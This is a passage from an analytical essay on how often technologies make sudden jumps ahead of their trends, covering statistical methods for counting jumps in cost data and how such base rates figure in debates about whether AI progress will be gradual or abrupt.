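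The difference between the medians substantially affects jump sizes. Halving a cost in one year is a jump of about nine years for a technology that improves by 0.07 a year, but less than five years for one that improves by 0.12. If the patent estimates are right, the same sudden improvement would usually be a jump of fewer years in a representative collection than in the Santa Fe data.

The comparison warrants caution because the patent rates describe performance, while the Santa Fe rates mostly describe cost. The two can differ greatly. The cost of hard disk drives fell by 0.58 a year, while the patent estimate for magnetic storage is 0.195. For memory chips, the rates are close, at 0.45 and 0.41. Singh and colleagues also left out domains with fewer than 100 patents, which may include important emerging technologies.

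A more basic problem is that the formula comes from the same kind of measured technologies whose selection is in question. If citations relate to progress differently in unmeasured technologies, the formula will give the wrong rates for them, and there are no measurements to check those rates against. This matters most for software, where the highest estimate is 2.29 a year, or nearly a tenfold annual improvement.

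And because the patent data give only average rates, they can't show whether the missing technologies improved steadily or in jumps.

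## Calculating how often jumps occur

A jump rate is the number of jumps divided by the number of opportunities for one to happen. Both numbers depend on the researcher's choices, so it is best to make those choices before looking for jumps.

### A counting procedure

1. Define the reference class, the metric and the threshold. "Jumps of at least ten years in the unit cost of mass-produced goods" is specific enough to count, while "breakthroughs in manufacturing" is not.
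2. Choose a denominator: technologies, years or data points.
3. Write down a rule for working out the earlier trend, apply it to every series, and count the jumps.
4. Calculate the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced that count.
5. List the known biases and say whether each makes the rate too high or too low.

The best denominator for a jump rate depends on the question. A rate per technology suits asking whether a technology will ever jump, but it is affected by how many years the data cover. If jumps happen at a constant rate of 0.1% a year, a 15-year series has a 1.5% chance of containing one and a 500-year series has a 39% chance. A rate per year avoids that problem and is more useful for thinking about the next decade. A rate per data point suits series of record-breaking values, which come at irregular intervals.

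For the Santa Fe data, the reference class could be the products in Farmer and Lafond's 53 improving series. The metric could be unit cost, and the threshold could be a ten-year jump within one year. The denominator would then be at most 949 yearly changes.

### How unusual a ten-year jump is

To get ten years ahead of its trend in one year, a cost has to fall by ten times the drift more than expected. Dividing by the volatility shows how unusual that would be:

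threshold in volatilities = 10|μ| / K

The table applies this to five series. Its last two columns concern the count of actual jumps, which comes later.

| Technology | Yearly changes | Ten-year threshold in volatilities | t | Largest possible one-year jump, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 37 | 21 | 12.7 | 3 |
| DRAM | 36 | 12 | 7.1 | 6 |
| DNA sequencing | 12 | 10 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Photovoltaics | 33 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 12 |
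| Primary aluminum | 39 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 65 |

If shocks follow a normal distribution and the estimated drift of each series is exactly right, chance alone should produce about 0.25 ten-year jumps across all 53 series. Nearly all of that comes from primary aluminum. A researcher who found several ten-year jumps in the other series could rule out ordinary noise as the cause.

The measure stops working as the drift approaches zero, because the threshold shrinks with it. For motor gasoline, one of the 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped, ten years of progress is only about 0.16 times the volatility, so gasoline would "jump" by ten years in more than 40% of years.

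A more common problem is that nobody knows the true drift. It has to be estimated from the years before the possible jump, and an estimate based on only a few years can easily be much too low, which makes one year of ordinary progress look like many years' worth. The table gives the chance that a technology with only normal noise will seem to make a ten-year jump in any one year. In about half of the 53 series, the volatility is no larger than the drift, so the middle column describes a fairly typical product.

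| Yearly changes used for the trend | Volatility equal to drift | Volatility twice the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| True drift known | Practically zero | Practically zero |

A five-year window leaves 684 yearly changes to test. Repeating the calculation with each series' own drift and volatility gives roughly ten false jumps, about one of which would pass the 100-year threshold. A ten-year window gives about five false jumps among 429 changes. So someone who applied the formula mechanically would probably find several jumps in these data even if none had occurred.

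One remedy is to count a jump only if the earlier drift is at least twice its standard error. With m earlier changes, a ten-year jump then has to exceed the trend by at least 20/√m volatilities, which is 8.9 for five changes and 4.5 for twenty. This serves part of the purpose of AI Impacts' robustness test without relying on anyone's judgment. It uses only the years before the possible jump, so a large jump can't disqualify its own series, as it can in Farmer and Lafond's significance test. However, it excludes many slow technologies, where a jump of a given number of years takes the least improvement. Volatility estimated from five changes is also unreliable, so a longer window is better where the data allow it.

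### The range of rates behind a small count

If the true rate is 0.1% a year, the 949 yearly changes should contain about one jump, and there is a 39% chance that they contain none. The next table shows which rates are consistent with different counts if jumps are independent. For a count of zero, the upper limit is the rate that would give a 5% chance of finding none, which is roughly three divided by the number of changes.

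| Jumps found in 949 changes | Estimated yearly rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.32% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.003% to 0.59% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.03% to 0.76% |
| 5 | 0.53% | 0.17% to 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.05% | 0.51% to 1.9% |

If the researcher uses some of the years to establish trends, the upper limit on the jump rate when no jumps are found rises from 0.32% to 0.44% with a five-year window and 0.70% with a ten-year one. Shocks shared between products also raise the limit. If jumps in the chemical series come only from industry-wide events that affect ten products at once, the 574 chemical changes give only about 57 independent chances to see a jump. Adding the 375 changes in other sectors brings the total to 432, which gives a limit of 0.69% instead of 0.32%.

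Estimating a rate to within about a factor of two takes around ten jumps. If the rate is 0.1% a year, observing ten jumps takes about 10,000 independent yearly changes, more than ten times as many as the Santa Fe series contain. Even then, the interval around the estimate would account only for chance, not for jumps identified in error. Ten false jumps caused by badly estimated trends in the Santa Fe series would give a rate of about 1%, with an interval no wider than ten real jumps would give.

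### The count in the 53 series

Counting every jump requires the yearly values, which are available to download from Our World in Data. But the summary statistics that Farmer and Lafond published are enough to count the large jumps, at least when the trend is defined as the average of a series' other years.

A single jump of D years in a series of n yearly changes keeps t, the statistic in their significance test, at or below 1 + n/D. The largest jump that a series could contain is therefore

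D = n / (t − 1)

None of the 53 series contains a large one-year jump. Primary aluminum comes closest to the 100-year threshold, with a maximum of about 65 years.

The same formula also rules out ten-year jumps in about three-quarters of the series. Most of the remaining dozen or so are slow or noisy, such as methanol, benzene and electric ranges. A ten-year jump is possible in these series, but their statistics don't show that one happened. Because the published figures are rounded, a few borderline series could belong in either group.

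The absence of large jumps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the significance test would have removed any of the 47 shorter series that had one. That leaves the 262 yearly changes in the six long series. None of them is a large jump, so the upper limit on how often large jumps occur is 1.1% a year instead of 0.32%. A jump could also be larger when measured only against the years before it, if progress was slower then. For most of the 13 dropped series, the formula gives no useful limit, so only the yearly values can show whether they contain large jumps.

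Someone who does the full count should report these biases alongside it:

| Feature of the cost data | Effect on the jump rate | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trend estimated from a few years | Too high | Test whether the earlier trend differs from zero |
| Shortages, price wars and changing markups | Too high | Look for a reversal and for cost records |
| Copying errors and duplicate series | Too high | Trace the price and compare the pairs |
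| Significance test on whole series | Too low | Add the 13 dropped series and report them separately |
| Yearly averages | Too low | Also test two-year changes |
| New products starting new series | Too low as a rate for technology in general | Add data on performance |

These biases don't cancel out predictably. The ones that raise the rate mainly add moderate jumps, while the significance test removes large ones, so the data probably overstate how often jumps occur at the lower threshold and understate it at the higher one.

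### The test for heavy tails

Farmer and Lafond's model assumes that shocks are normally distributed. They found little evidence for heavy tails, which would mean that extreme shocks are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Heavy tails should make jumps more common too, but Farmer and Lafond didn't design their test to determine whether jumps are rare.

Researchers found that real forecast errors were larger than a simple random walk predicts. To find out why, they simulated random walks with shocks from a Student distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal one. The heavy-tailed shocks increased the errors mostly at short horizons. Autocorrelation increased them at medium and long horizons as well, which matched the real errors better. The simulations are good evidence that heavy tails aren't the main reason for the large errors, but they provide little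 information about events that might happen once in a thousand years.

Farmer and Lafond also compared the whole distribution of errors with the one their model predicts. The fit was acceptable, since 16% to 21% of simulated data sets, depending on the measure, deviated from the prediction more than the real data did. But a jump could easily go unnoticed because the comparison measures the fit across the entire distribution. A jump in the middle of a 15-value series affects only 41 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about 0.6%.

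The five-year windows make extreme shocks even harder to detect. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by a volatility estimated from only five changes. That estimate is sometimes far too low, so an ordinary shock looks enormous. The model therefore predicts a heavy-tailed distribution of scaled errors even when the shocks are normally distributed. About 1 in 270 scaled errors should be five or more in a given direction, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a normal distribution. A real jump also inflates the estimated volatility for the next five years, which makes later errors look smaller.

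Longer windows would help with the second problem, but not with the shortage of data. If the shocks in all 53 series followed the heavier-tailed of the two Student distributions that Farmer and Lafond simulated, with the same volatilities, the data would contain about one ten-year jump on average. With normal shocks, the average would be about 0.25. Finding no jumps or one jump would be unsurprising in either case.

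### Why the published rates differ

AI Impacts found that 32% of trends had at least one large robust jump, that the chance of one averaged 0.1% per trend per year, and that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. These rates describe the same jumps with different denominators. At 0.1% a year, a trend needs about 390 years of history to have a 32% chance of at least one jump, which is plausible for a collection that includes ships, bridges and pyramids. If new data points arrive about every 14 years, a 1.4% chance per data point also works out to 0.1% a year.

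AI Impacts' pooled figure of about 0.02% a year differs from 0.1% because it is averaged differently. Suppose one trend has a jump in 100 years of data and another has none in 5,000 years. Averaging their separate rates of 1% and 0% gives 0.5% a year, while pooling them gives one jump in 5,100 years, or 0.02% a year. Averaging separate rates gives short and long trends equal weight, while pooling gives most of the weight to ancient history, when progress was slow and records were poor.

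Using the wrong denominator can change a prediction considerably. AI Impacts' rate per data point predicts almost four large jumps in the 262 yearly changes of the six long Santa Fe series, so finding none would be surprising. Its rate per year predicts about a quarter of a jump, so we should expect to find none. The rate per year is the better one to use because AI Impacts' data points are often many years apart.

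Sempere's figures, from a general list of 50 technologies, differ from AI Impacts' mainly because of selection and definitions. He found jumps that seemed big to him in 24% of the technologies, and guessed that 8% had jumps that would prove large and robust. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval would be 3% to 19% around his 8% and 19% to 47% around AI Impacts' 32%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but AI Impacts searched for trends with jumps, so its share should be higher.

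The yearly rates agree much better. Multiplying Sempere's 8% by his estimate of 1% a year for technologies that do jump gives 0.08% a year, close to AI Impacts' 0.1%. This agreement is partly luck, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump, which raises its rate, but included centuries of slow early progress, which lowers it. Sempere's yearly figure counts no time before 1750. A rate of 0.1% a year is a reasonable rough figure for large jumps in performance, but the two studies don't independently confirm it.

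AI Impacts also calculated the share of total progress that came from jumps, a measure that depends less on how often someone recorded a value. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, or 38% in trends with at least one such jump. A rate of one jump per thousand years can therefore make jumps seem less important than they were.

### How people use the rates in arguments about AI

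AI Impacts starts its analysis of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive through a jump from what it calls an "extremely low base rate for all technologies." It then looks for reasons to think AGI is different and finds none of them convincing, though it considers the question open. When AI Impacts wrote this, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. It later found 88. "Extremely low" still fairly describes a rate of 0.1% a year, but not the frequency of jumps in a collection where more than half the trends had one of at least ten years.

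Several of AI Impacts' replies to arguments for a jump also rely on the base rate. One argument is that after developers build the first AGI, they can cheaply run many copies. AI Impacts replies that almost every product is expensive to develop and cheaper to reproduce, so if this caused jumps, jumps would be common. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. If databases miss many jumps, the starting estimate is too low and these replies are weaker.

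Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase. This would let developers test safety measures on each generation of models and prepare for the next. One of the plan's four reasons for this assumption is the rate of jumps in the same history. The others concern AI itself, and include evidence that average scores across many tasks are fairly predictable and that models rarely go from chance performance to above 90% on a task in one step.

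DeepMind also explains why jumps should be rare in a field with heavy investment. Researchers in such a field divide the work into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems are alternatives to one another, overall progress is a sum of many contributions, so one breakthrough has a limited effect.

The historical rate doesn't quite fit DeepMind's assumption, because AI Impacts measures jumps against time and DeepMind means jumps relative to resources. A sudden increase in spending could put a technology decades ahead of its trend without making it improve unusually fast for the money. Only AI Impacts would count that as a jump. DeepMind explicitly allows for AI progress to speed up sharply over time if AI systems take over much of the research. It also accepts that a large enough change in how people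 build AI could make the historical comparison irrelevant.

Some critics doubt that other technologies are relevant at all. In late 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, who all study the risks of advanced AI, debated this with several colleagues. One of them, Rob Bensinger, imagined an undiscovered algorithm that could do science as well as a person without much computing power. He saw no reason why the history of ship sizes or bridge lengths should bear on whether such an algorithm exists. Yudkowsky compared the method to predicting the rise of humans from earlier animals' improvements at surviving in different temperatures.

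Carl Shulman replied that the historical record shows how progress is usually distributed. When thousands or millions of people contribute to a field, he said, a single idea rarely transforms it, and this has been true of computer science too. Cotra argued that bridges and AI only need to be alike in that people try hard to improve them. This defense works better for some of AI Impacts' metrics than for others. Many people wanted cheaper transport, but few were trying to build the largest possible ship, and most of the jumps came from metrics like ship size.

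People who don't know whether a particular algorithm exists still need a starting estimate, even though, as Bensinger points out, a historical rate can't reveal whether it does. Their choice of estimate affects what they conclude from later evidence. *a prior for technological discontinuities* arrived at 24% for big jumps, while Rohin Shah, another participant, thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5%, according to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the debate. Evidence that is five times as likely if AI is going to jump as if it isn't would raise a 5% estimate to 21% and a 24% estimate to 61%.

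Part of the difference is that the 24% covers a technology's whole history, while the debate was mainly about a jump around the time AI reaches human-level ability. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large jump in any particular ten-year period is about 1%. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and less as disagreements about the technology itself. The debate over bridges and ships fits that description well, because both sides accepted most of the historical facts and disagreed about whether they mattered.

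Data on AI avoid the problem of comparing AI with bridges, but they cover a much shorter period. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) found that improvements in world records for finishing video games quickly followed a power law. They applied the same approach to machine learning benchmarks and concluded that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this kind of statistical evidence as suggestive and warns that past trends are a poor guide to rare conceptual breakthroughs.

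More recent data do show an abrupt change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examines four measures of AI capability from 2023 onward and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation involves reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-time improvement, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Grace noticed a similar pattern in older technologies, where jumps often coincided with a change in the rate of progress. The change in AI may not amount to ten years of progress, but in a field improving this quickly, even one or two years of progress at once can matter a great deal.

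A sudden improvement on a benchmark may not be sudden across the economy. Some research suggests that language models can go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* describes a study that used thousands of real work tasks to test whether such surges are typical. A study like this is more relevant to workers and employers than a jump rate for all technologies.

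A low jump rate also doesn't mean that AI will advance slowly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that many arguments for a sudden takeoff also support a fast but continuous one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI systems automated AI research and each improvement sped up the next, and its analysis does not depend on any jumps. If the speed of progress doubled every year, for example, the formula would never show a jump of more than one year when comparing each year with the one before, but after ten years progress would be about a thousand times as fast.
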